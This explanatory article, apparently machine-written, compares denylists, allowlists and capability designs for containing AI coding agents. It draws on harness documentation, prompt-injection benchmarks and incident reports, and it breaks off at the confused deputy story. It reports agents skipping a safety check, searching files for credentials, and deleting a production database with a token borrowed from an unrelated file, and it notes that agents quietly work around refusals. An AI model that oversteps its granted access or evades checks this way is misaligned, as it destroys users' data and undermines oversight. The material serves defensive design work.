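# Denylists, allowlists and capabilities for containing AI agents

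## What denylists, allowlists and capabilities are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its outputs as actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system), program code or tool calls. Containing an agent means limiting what those actions can do, whatever text the model produces. There are three broad ways to do this. A denylist names forbidden items and lets everything else through, while an allowlist names permitted items and blocks everything else. A capability design gives the agent references to the things its task needs and no way to reach anything else.

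All three come from computer security, where people developed them for ordinary programs. They are now urgently needed for language models because coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, work directly on users' computers, with access to the users' files and accounts.

### From text to action

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and some arguments. Another program, which developers call the harness, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses that result to produce its next output, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no request. Every check on an agent depends on the gap between the request and its execution, and whoever runs the tool controls what happens between the two. When a model provider runs a tool on its own servers,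 as Anthropic does with web search, the developer's application usually learns of the call after it has happened, too late to check it first.

By default, the harness carries out requests with a great deal of power. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that its user could run. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks. Only 11 had a true equivalent and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Their explanation is that operating systems were designed on the assumption that a running program may be hostile, while the builders of agents treated the model as a cooperative component.

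One reason to doubt that cooperation is the risk of prompt injection, where an agent reads text in its material and takes it as an instruction. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment gives the example of a project's README, its introductory file, with unusual instructions that the agent incorporates into its actions. The user's request and the file's contents reach the same model, which Li and colleagues say cannot tell them apart.

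The other reason is that the model itself may be untrusted, meaning that its operators plan for the possibility that it acts against their wishes and don't rely on its good behavior for safety. A model can be untrusted even if nobody has caught it misbehaving and no outsider has planted anything.

A check needs much the same design whether the adversary works through prompt injection or is the model itself. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) assume an adversary who uses prompt injection and knows the rules. They treat everything before the check as untrusted, including the model, the harness and anything either has read. These assumptions would work just as well if the model were the adversary.

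### Guards, monitors and isolation

An output filter is any check on what a model produces before a person sees it or a machine executes it. The check can be anything from a list of banned phrases to a second language model that judges the output. It is more useful to distinguish filters by when they run and what information they have at that point.

A guard judges an output before anyone uses it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a guard as a computable function $F(u, w)$ of the prompt $u$ and the output $w$. The guard blocks the output if the value is 1 and passes it if the value is 0. A monitor watches each action just before it happens and can stop it. In the paper's notation, when a program has performed the sequence of actions $s$ and is about to perform $a$, the monitor computes $\mu(sa)$ and stops the program if the result is 1.

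Suppose an agent writes a forty-line script. A guard has to predict what the script will do by reading it, while a monitor can let it run and wait for it to try to open a file. If a rule bans a specified set of actions, the monitor can enforce it without error by stopping the program just before it takes any of them. But the monitor must see every action and be able to stop it, which is hard to achieve on a real computer.

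The same software can be both a monitor and a guard. A harness that inspects each tool call is monitoring the agent, since each call is one of the agent's actions. But if a call contains a script to run, the harness can judge the script only by its text, so it acts as a guard toward the script.

Isolation is a boundary that the operating system, a container or a virtual machine imposes from outside the program. A container gives a program its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. According to Anthropic's page on sandbox environments, permission settings determine whether a tool call runs, and isolation limits what the call can reach once it runs. By that standard, a classifier that reviews every action is not isolation, however good it is. Claude Code's built-in sandbox isolates only shell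 commands, and the agent's file tools run directly on the host unless the user puts the whole process inside a boundary. Isolation blocks only what it is configured to block, so an isolated agent with a network connection can still leak anything it can read.

A language-level sandbox is meant to achieve a similar effect with less overhead by restricting untrusted code inside the same interpreter or runtime that runs the trusted program. For instance, it might remove the functions that open files before running a user's script. The trusted and untrusted code share a process, and often objects in memory, so the restriction is only as good as the language's ability to keep them apart.

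### Lists and references

Chen and Lin give a formal definition of a denylist for shell commands. A deny rule $r$ is a yes-or-no test on a command $c$ and its arguments $a$, and a denylist $L$ blocks the command if any of its rules matches:

$$\bigvee_{r \in L} r(c, a) = \top$$

A denylist checks the form of a command, but the command's effect isn't determined until it runs. The list also blocks only what its writers thought to include.

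An allowlist can use the same kind of test as a denylist, with the opposite default. This difference affects details such as how Claude Code treats symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, an allow rule takes effect only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule takes effect if either does.

Most coding agents use both lists and add a middle category. The harness blocks commands on the denylist, runs commands on the allowlist, and refers everything else to the user or to a second model. In Claude Code, deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The middle category is weaker than it looks because users accept most approval requests. Chen and Lin cite a figure of 93%.

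The harness, not the model, applies these rules. Telling the agent in its prompt to leave a file alone may well change what it attempts, but the agent can still open the file. Under a classic standard for access checks, a program must be unable to bypass or tamper with the checks, and people must be able to verify them. Li and colleagues find that prompt rules meet none of these requirements.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, explains it with two ways of copying a file on Unix. In the first, the user gives a copying program two file names. A name is only text, so the program has to open the files itself, and since the user might have typed any name, it needs the right to open every file the user can. In the second,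 the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The program then needs no right to open anything, because the open files act as capabilities and give it all the authority the job requires.

The rights that the copying program needed in the first case are ambient authority: rights that a program has merely because of who runs it, without anyone handing them over for the task. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, describe it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected" by its user, and compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work like this. (It also opens the way to the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its own rights.)

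Giving a program open files does not contain it if it also keeps its ambient authority. On an ordinary Unix system, the copying program in the second case can still open all of the user's other files, even though it does not need to. This is why Miller and Shapiro say that capability systems differ from ordinary ones mainly in what they take away. Similarly, a programming language that serves as a capability system must prevent code from forging references, reaching into another object's private state, or communicating through shared global variables. C++ does not qualify because a program can forge a reference by turning an integer into a pointer.

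The word "capabilities" also has other meanings. In writing about AI, it usually means what a model can do. In the POSIX standard for Unix systems, it means a fixed set of privilege flags, such as the one that allows a process to change the owner of any file. These flags are far too coarse to be capabilities in the sense used here.

### The two kinds of error

A check can fail by letting through something forbidden or by blocking something permitted. Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output on every prompt, permissive if it passes every permitted output on every prompt, and exact if it is both. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses "sound" in the same way but calls a guardrail "complete" if it blocks only what is dangerous.

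A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but it is hard to be both. For some policies it is impossible, because Amer and colleagues prove that a guard on a model that can produce any string can be exact only if some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids.

Under these definitions, a guard that misses even once in a million outputs is unsound. Whether that miss matters depends on whether someone is looking for it. A guard that wrongly blocks an agent leaves work unfinished, and Amer and colleagues add that an overcautious guard may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needed.

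If an item is missing from a denylist, something forbidden gets through, while an item missing from an allowlist stops the agent from doing part of its job, and someone will probably notice and complain. An allowlist lets forbidden things through when one of its entries is too broad. In a capability design, the corresponding mistakes happen earlier, when someone gives the agent too much access or too little.

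### A folder with a password file in it

Suppose an agent must tidy a project folder by deleting leftovers, renaming files and sorting files into subfolders. The folder also holds a file of passwords, whose contents the agent must not read. A document in the project might contain an injected instruction to collect the passwords, or the model might be untrusted and try to collect them without being told to.

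**The denylist** names programs that may not open the file. Chen and Lin found a real one in an open-source project. Each of its six rules pairs a common program for displaying or searching text with a pattern that matches the names of files where developers keep secrets. Many other programs can print the same files. To protect them, the list would have to name every program on the machine that can read a file, including those installed later and any that the agent writes itself.

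Anthropic acknowledges this limit in Claude Code. A rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognizes as file commands, but not a command that reads the file without naming it or a script that opens the file itself. Guidance from the University of Vermont also warns that the file tools and the shell are two paths to the same data, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

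For a rule that binds every process, Anthropic points users to the operating-system sandbox. That rule can still be a denylist, but it lists the file where the six rules list programs, and this changes the task completely. One entry is enough to protect that file, because every program has to go through the operating system to open it. (If there is a second copy of the passwords under another name, one entry is not enough.)

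**The allowlist** names the few programs the agent may run, such as programs that list file names, move files and create folders. Its author can ignore every other program on the machine, but has to be right about everything the listed programs can do, with any arguments. A program that displays text wouldn't damage the project, but it could reveal the passwords, which is the concern here. Even a program that only moves files could put the passwords somewhere less protected.

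The author also has to allow every program the agent needs for its work. If the agent should check that its tidying broke nothing, it needs to run the project's tests. A test runner executes whatever code is in the project, including code the agent has just edited, so allowing the test runner in effect allows nearly any program.

In **the capability design**, whoever sets up the task gives the agent a reference to a folder that contains only the material to tidy, so the agent never receives the file. With today's tools, the nearest equivalent is often isolation, where the agent runs in a container that holds the project without its secrets. Anthropic's deployment guide advises excluding credential files from a folder before giving an agent access to it, even if the access is read-only. If the task requires a password, for example to call an outside service, the guide recommends a proxy outside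 the agent's boundary that adds the password to each outgoing request. The agent can then use the service without seeing the password, though it can still misuse the service in any way the proxy allows.

Capabilities can keep an agent from reading a password file without anyone having to predict which programs it will run or how it will phrase its commands. However, someone has to know that the file is there and remove any ambient authority that would let the agent fetch it. The protection also fails if anything else the agent can reach passes the contents along. Miller and Shapiro stress that a program without permission to read a file can still learn its contents if another program that has permission sends it a copy. Another drawback is that the agent cannot tidy the password file or warn anyone that it is in the wrong folder, because as far as the agent can tell, the file does not exist.

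## The case for listing what is forbidden

Many developers write denylists, even though the password file makes them look like a poor choice. Chen and Lin found denylists for Claude Code in 24,453 public GitHub repositories, along with 1,253 for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 142 for OpenAI's Codex. These counts exclude private projects and rules in personal settings. The 1,709 lists that Chen and Lin analyzed are short, with 13,332 rules in total, or about eight each. More of these rules cover deleting files than any other operation in the study.

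The case for a denylist is that it takes almost no effort and stops common accidents even when nobody is paying attention. Its defenders don't have to believe that it is complete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes about one of the company's own lists that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### The three-list gate

Suppose an agent asks to run a single line that runs a project's tests and then pushes the code to a shared repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits the line into its two commands, strips certain wrappers (such as one that sets a time limit) and compares each command with its rules:

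1. If either command matches a deny rule, Claude Code refuses. This includes commands nested inside a loop or inside another command.
2. If either command matches an ask rule, the user has to confirm.
3. If both commands match allow rules, or belong to a built-in set of read-only commands, the line runs without a question.
4. Anything else goes to the user or, in auto mode, to a model-based classifier that decides in the user's place.

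A user who approves a command can also tell Claude Code not to ask again, which usually saves a new rule to the allowlist. The allowlist therefore grows as people work, while the denylist changes only when someone edits it.

Claude Code treats doubtful commands cautiously. If a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule still matches it, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is one of a few known to be safe. If Claude Code can't parse a command, it asks the user for approval. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context.

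In Codex, the rules have the narrower job of controlling which commands may run outside the agent's sandbox. The operating system enforces this sandbox, and network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. OpenAI's *Rules* lists three possible decisions (forbidden, prompt and allow), and the most restrictive one applies if several rules match. Codex splits simple chains of commands as Claude Code does, but applies the rules to a more complicated script as a single unit. OpenAI still marks the feature as experimental, which probably explains why Chen and Lin found so few lists for it.

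In OpenCode's gate, by contrast, the last matching rule wins. OpenCode's *Permissions* gives "ask" as the outcome when no rule matches, but this rarely matters because every agent starts with a rule that allows everything. The main exception is that OpenCode asks before reading the files where developers usually keep secrets. A user who adds only deny rules therefore gets something close to a pure denylist, with almost nothing in the "ask" category. Because a later allow rule can undo an earlier deny rule, OpenCode also offers policies that run after all the rules and can only deny. An organization can use these policies to block a command that a project's rules would allow.

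Makers also disagree about ask rules, the category between allow and deny. In Docker's agent software, an allow rule overrides an ask rule, while Claude Code does the reverse. All of them let users set commands to be refused automatically.

### Why people use denylists

An allowlist is hard to write because nobody knows in advance what a useful agent will need to run. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a Claude Code user describes spending a week on templates with more than 80 allowed patterns. The agent kept combining commands, the prompts kept coming, and the user eventually replaced the patterns with a broad allowance. (The author adds that Claude Code's current documentation describes separate checks on each part of a combined command, so some of the prompts may have had another cause.)

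Many other users seem to have in effect allowed their agents to run anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It puts those who allow any shell command outright at 5%, and those whose rules allow a language interpreter at another 43%. Allowing an interpreter is nearly equivalent to allowing every command, because the agent can use it to run any program it writes. These users can still benefit from a few deny rules. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, enforces its deny rules even when the user auto-approves everything else.

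Isolation takes work too. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and any task that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. A deny rule takes one line. In Claude Code, an ordinary deny rule can only take permissions away, so its author doesn't need to understand the rest of the configuration. A team can keep its rules in version control next to the code, where anyone can read them. In Codex, a rule can also include a reason and examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks the examples when it loads the file.

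The reasons given for forbidding commands also make wrong refusals less disruptive. OpenAI advises rule authors to include an alternative in the reason, and Codex may show this text when it blocks a command, so that the agent can continue working. The drawback is that an agent good at finding another way to finish its task may also find another way to do what the author wanted to prevent.

A central denylist also helps an organization because employees can't loosen it. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes a deny rule in centrally managed settings as absolute. By contrast, users can widen the access that the sandbox gives to shell commands, even though the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox's limits.

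Perhaps the strongest argument for denylists is that people are bad at reviewing an agent's requests. Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure Chen and Lin cite from Anthropic's account of auto mode. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when there is something substantial to read.

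Anthropic also tested reviewers directly. It hired 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to argue for replacing the user with a classifier. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. A deny rule blocks a matching command no matter how many commands came before it.

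Defenders add that a denylist is only one layer. Anthropic recommends pairing rules with its sandbox, and in auto mode Claude Code applies deny rules before a request reaches the classifier. How much the denylist matters depends on which other layers are on. Codex has a sandbox by default, but a Claude Code user has to enable one, and OpenCode's default rules let the agent read and edit most files outside the project without asking. Chen and Lin call the denylist the "load-bearing" part of the gate because users so rarely refuse a request.

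### Accidents and adversaries

A deny rule checks only the form of a command, so Anthropic warns in its documentation that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". This is a serious weakness against an adversary. Chen and Lin assume one, and they found gaps in most of the lists they tested. But an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to disguise its commands. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. It presumably used the ordinary command, which a one-line rule would have blocked.

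Other incidents in the log fit this description less well. When a deployment failed a safety check, an agent retried with an option that skips the check. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching files for other credentials. Anthropic calls such behavior overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. An overeager agent looks for ways around obstacles, including a denylist, even though it isn't hiding anything.

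### The PocketOS deletion

An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how this can go wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

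The most detailed account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, separate from the system customers use, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it took from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed volume deletion, and Railway's API (the interface programs use to send Railway requests) carried out the deletion immediately. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

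Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives much the same sequence of events. He disputes Crane's claim that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens, though he admits that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. He reports that Railway has since recovered all the data.

PocketOS did have rules against destructive actions, but they were written instructions to the model, some in Cursor's system prompt and some in the project's own files. One rule, which the agent quoted afterward, prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule did not stop the deletion, because no software enforced it. It also named git commands, while the agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway. As Crane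 puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He mentions no enforced denylist, so the case is not direct evidence of how one performs.

Developers often rely on written instructions in this way, and many of those instructions could not become deny rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public examples of CLAUDE.md, the file in which developers leave instructions for Claude Code. A language model picked out 870 security rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample of the results. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A developer can turn an instruction not to run a particular command into a deny rule. But no built-in control in Claude Code can enforce "never commit secrets", because none can recognize a secret in the contents of a commit.

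Enforcement makes a difference when a rule can be written. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents tasks that tempted them to make forbidden requests to a mock web service. In some runs, a gate in front of the service blocked those requests. With the gate, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps (3 without a file of written rules and 2 with one), and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. These numbers are small, and a scripting error prevented Dhuri from testing whether the written rules changed the agents' behavior when there was no gate. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when it followed a written rule that conflicted with its tasks.

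Dhuri's gate was a denylist, but it sat in front of the service and listed forbidden requests, so it didn't matter which program the agent used to send them. A denylist of shell commands would have worked less well at PocketOS. Enforcing the git rule as written would have changed nothing, and a rule against the delete command in Railway's command-line tool would have missed a request sent straight to the API. Blocking the general-purpose program that sent the request would have worked, but it would also have prevented a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic's documentation suggests denying such programs and giving the agent a separate tool that fetches web pages only from an allowlist of domains.

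The bigger problem is that someone at PocketOS would have had to foresee the danger to write a deny rule against it. Crane writes that the company didn't know the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if it had known, so anyone there who knew enough to write the right rule would have removed the token instead.

Railway's own fix, described in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), was to have the API keep a deleted volume for 48 hours so that the customer can restore it, as the company's dashboard already did. The fix forbids nothing, and it protects the customer's data whichever program sends the delete request.

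## The case for permitting only what is listed

Nobody at PocketOS wrote a rule against deleting volumes through Railway's API, because nobody there knew the agent could do it. An allowlist that names only the operations a task needs blocks every other operation, including those nobody thought to forbid.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing protection in computer systems. The principle, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Designers then have to justify each access they allow, but not the ones they refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that in any large system some objects will get too little thought, and that it is safer if access to those objects is denied by default.

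### How each list fails

They also argue that gaps in an allowlist are found sooner, because they block ordinary work and somebody complains. A gap in a denylist doesn't affect normal use, so it can stay open for years until an incident or a deliberate search exposes it.

Both kinds of mistake appear in the history of XStream, a Java library that converts objects to XML and back. A malicious file could make the library build objects that run an attacker's code, so XStream had a default denylist of dangerous types. openSUSE's change log, *File xstream.changes of Package xstream.17071*, lists 14 vulnerabilities from 2021 that affected programs relying on that denylist. XStream's developers then switched to an allowlist by default because a denylist "cannot be secured for general purpose", according to Launchpad's *CVE 2021-39146*, an entry for one of the 14. Users who had already set up a minimal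 allowlist were safe from that vulnerability.

After the switch, developers of Spring, a framework that works with XStream, complained in *Convenient configuration of type permissions for XStream 1.4.18* that the library now raises its error for forbidden types "very commonly". They proposed a setting that makes it easier for users to list the types they need.

This argument assumes that someone hears about a refusal and repairs the list sensibly. A user who is tired of refusals may add a far too broad entry, as many Claude Code users have done by allowing a language interpreter. When the harness refuses an agent's request, the agent may look for another way to finish the task without mentioning the refusal. An allowlist for agents therefore needs a log that people read, because otherwise its gaps can go unnoticed too.

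### When the platform grows

An allowlist blocks any feature added to a platform after the list was written until someone permits it, whereas a denylist allows the feature until someone forbids it. Linux programmers face this choice when they use seccomp, which restricts the system calls (requests to the kernel) that a program can make. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends an allowlist, because programmers must update a denylist whenever Linux adds a potentially dangerous system call.

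As an illustration, suppose a platform offers 200 operations, of which 20 are dangerous and 30 others are useful to a certain agent. A denylist blocks the 20 dangerous operations, an allowlist permits only the 30 useful ones, and both lists are correct at first. The platform then adds 40 operations a year, of which 4 are dangerous and 2 others would help the agent. Nobody updates either list for three years.

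| | First day | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on the platform | 200 | 320 |
| Dangerous operations open under the denylist | 0 | 12 |
| Dangerous operations open under the allowlist | 0 | 0 |
| Useful operations closed under the allowlist | 0 | 6 |

An allowlist can also take less work to keep current. The denylist's author has to examine all 120 new operations to find the 12 dangerous ones, while the allowlist's author only has to examine those that somebody asks for. This advantage shrinks if the agent needs most of the new operations, and disappears if the danger comes from a change to something the list already permits, such as a new option in an allowed program.

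An agent that can install software or write scripts expands its own platform within a single session, much faster than anyone could extend a denylist.

### Counting the good and the bad

The best-known argument against denylists comes from Marcus Ranum, who wrote firewall software in the 1990s. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) ranks "Default Permit" first and "Enumerating Badness" second. Ranum thinks listing threats made sense at first, when defenders knew of about 15 ways to break into a network and could consider each one. By 2005, a typical antivirus product recognized more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer and preferred to keep track of those.

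The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets all the world's viruses against one man's programs. A list of every legitimate program would be enormous too. Ranum only needs a list of what belongs on his own machine, but nobody else can sell him that list ready-made, whereas an antivirus company can sell the same denylist to everyone.

Ranum also describes an online banking project where the client wanted to divert known attacks away from its website. He persuaded the client instead to pass only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed web addresses, and he reports that the site has held up well. This is one anecdote from a committed advocate, and a bank's website is an easy case because its owner can list every valid address.

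Executives often tell Ranum that their networks are too complicated for such a list. He replies that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the technology is doing can't plan for capacity or disasters either. His reply is reasonable for a company's installed software but less convincing for a coding agent, which may need different commands for every task. The Claude Code user knew what the agent was for but still gave up after writing 80 patterns.

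In *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*, his half of a published exchange with Ranum, Bruce Schneier (2011) argues that the choice between an allowlist and a denylist depends on how many people should get in. An office gives keys to a few people, while a casino admits everyone except those in its black book. He thought general-purpose computers had mostly used denylists because people run such varied applications. The exceptions were computers in places like hotel lobbies, which might offer only a browser and a few business programs. He also worried about who controls the list, since a company that decides which programs may run also decides what its customers can do.

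By Schneier's test, an agent that only issues refunds is like the office, and a general coding agent is more like the casino. But the coding agent doesn't need all its possible commands at once. If someone or something can write a separate list for each task, each list could be much shorter than one covering everything the agent might do.

### The grain of an allowlist

An allowlist entry can name a program, a program with particular arguments, or the exact target of those arguments, such as one file or one bank account. A more specific entry leaves less room for misuse, but its author has to know more about the task in advance.

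*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of `send_money`, a tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the allowlist names only the tool, the agent can send any amount to anyone. An injected instruction that changes the account number will succeed, because the agent is still calling a permitted tool.

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, pairs ordinary tasks with attacks. Li and colleagues sorted its 629 pairs by the tools each attack needs. A coarse list that permits only the tools the user's task needs would stop the attack in 524 pairs, because the attack needs at least one other tool. In another 85, the attack needs only the task's own tools, with different arguments, so the list wouldn't stop it. The other 20 have no comparable malicious call. In the banking tasks, where arguments matter most, attacks that need only the task's own tools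 make up 42 of 144 pairs.

ToolFence writes a new list for each task. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model sees the user's request $q$ and a set of vetted tool descriptions, and proposes what the task should permit. For a transfer, the entry is roughly

$$\texttt{send\_money}(\text{recipient} = r_q,\ \text{amount} = a_q), \qquad \kappa = 1$$

where $r_q$ and $a_q$ are the exact recipient and amount in the request, and $\kappa$ is the number of times the agent may use the entry. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then compares every call with the list. If the user asked to pay $100 to BillPay, that payment goes through. A payment of $100 to Mallory fails because the recipient is different, and a second payment to BillPay fails because the agent has spent its one use.

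Sometimes the request doesn't contain the value an entry should permit, such as when a user asks the agent to pay whoever is named on a certain bill. The entry can then require that the recipient appear in what a particular tool returned during the current session. Entries can also depend on the stage of the task, and they don't restrict harmless arguments. Li and colleagues call these entries capabilities, but ToolFence is a very fine-grained allowlist, because a monitor checks the agent's calls against a list of permitted ones and the agent never holds a reference that gives it the right to pay.

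On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defense and never with ToolFence. The agent completed 64.3% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 66.3%, and runs took 1.63 times as long. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, using Llama 3.3 70B on a benchmark called Agent Security Bench:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
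|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without new entries during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

Checking the tool but not its arguments still let more than half of the original attacks succeed. The last row of the table gives equally important evidence against allowlists. ToolFence normally lets an isolated language model add a missing entry during the task. With this feature turned off, the agent completed fewer tasks than it had with no defense at all, because even a list written for a single task left out steps the task turned out to need.

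A smaller experiment broke the results down further by check, using 285 unauthorized proposals and 227 legitimate ones. The full set of checks let through all the legitimate proposals and only 5 of the unauthorized ones. A check on the tool alone stopped just 31 of the 285, but this makes tool lists look worse than they are, because the researchers had deliberately added proposals that came at the wrong stage or relied on a permission that had already been used. The checks for those two problems caught 226. Of the other 59, the check on the tool stopped 31 and the check on where the arguments came from stopped 23.

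All five failures came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence can verify that the user named an account, but it cannot detect that someone tricked the user into naming it.

ToolFence did worst against attacks that unfold over many steps. On the AgentLAB benchmark, these attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without a defense. Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the model that adds entries to the allowlist. Adding entries makes the allowlist usable, but the model can grant too much when an attacker makes a harmful step look necessary for the task.

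### A gateway that refuses by default

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change the rules. By default, the gateway refuses calls to any tool the policy doesn't list. For a listed tool, it checks whether the user's role permits the call, then the arguments, and finally how often the tool has run. The default policy reserves the shell, file and email tools for the owner. Its allowlist of web addresses is empty, so the agent can't fetch any page until someone adds an address.

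The agent's software receives each refusal as an error with a reason, and the gateway records it in a tamper-evident log. This helps with silent refusals, as long as someone reads the log.

For files, however, aiAuthZ still relies partly on denylists. Its default policy lists system directories, cryptographic keys and the files where developers keep settings and secrets, and blocks access to them even for users who are allowed to use the file tools. This is probably a practical choice, since an owner can't list in advance every file an agent will need, while many sensitive files have well-known locations. But these rules don't protect a password file stored in an unexpected place.

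A denylist can also limit the damage from an allowlist entry that is too broad. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, lets developers use XStream in either an allowlist mode or a denylist mode. In both modes, Atlassian blocks its own list of dangerous types, even if a developer has allowed one of them.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios adapted from a published study of agent failures. The models that completed the whole test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this is expected, since a policy that denies a tool blocks calls to it. The more useful finding is that the result was the same for every model, so the owner didn't have to trust the model's judgment.

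The drawbacks showed up in a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that two models directed toward the attacker, but neither model had completed an attack even without a defense. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. That one refusal cut the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, so the test must have had very few such tasks. ToolFence's finer entries could have permitted the payment if the user's request had named the payee.

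Refusal by default also covers only the calls that reach the gateway. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala recommends disabling them and giving the agent no network route except through the gateway. The strongest proposed safeguard is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway, much as Anthropic's recommended proxy does, so that an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to use.

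## The case for granting only the authority a task needs

An agent that gets around a gateway can do little harm if only the gateway has the passwords. Advocates of capabilities would apply this idea everywhere, starting by limiting what a program can reach. They object that denylists and allowlists both filter requests from a program that already has the power to carry out the harmful ones, so wrongly allowing a single request can be disastrous.

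Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs some processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the player's clicks, and one file for saving the score. With only these, a corrupted copy could fail to run or report a false score. On an ordinary operating system, it can also delete any file the player can, or search the player's email for secrets to sell. Miller blames much of the insecurity of software on such excess authority and recommends the principle of least authority, under which each program gets only the authority it needs.

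The access token at PocketOS granted more authority than its task needed. If it had worked only for web domains, as the company intended, the agent's delete request would have failed, even though nobody had thought to forbid it.

Some sandboxes give a program a fixed set of rights when it starts, but Miller points out that the user often doesn't know what the program will need, and that its needs change as it runs. A fixed grant for Solitaire would have to cover every file where a player might want to save a score. Miller would instead grant authority as part of each request, so that choosing a file also gives the game access to it.

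### The first capability lists

Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn, at MIT, used it in their design for a hypothetical operating system that would run many people's programs at once. The system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry identifies an object, such as a segment of memory, and states what the computation may do with it. The program refers to an entry by its position in the list and cannot refer to an object that isn't there. Unix programs refer to open files by number in much the same way.

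One use Dennis and Van Horn had in mind for capability lists was debugging. A debugger can create a new, nearly empty list for a faulty program and copy in only the entries the program needs. The debugger can weaken an entry while copying it, for example by letting the program execute a segment but not read it. It can't pass on rights it doesn't have. If the program tries to use a missing entry, the system suspends it and notifies the debugger. A harness that starts an agent could use the same arrangement.

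Under an allowlist, a program can name anything, and a check then decides whether to permit the request. A capability list may look similar, but it prevents the program from even expressing a request for something it doesn't have. Each request the program makes also specifies which of its rights it is using.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, explains why this matters with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

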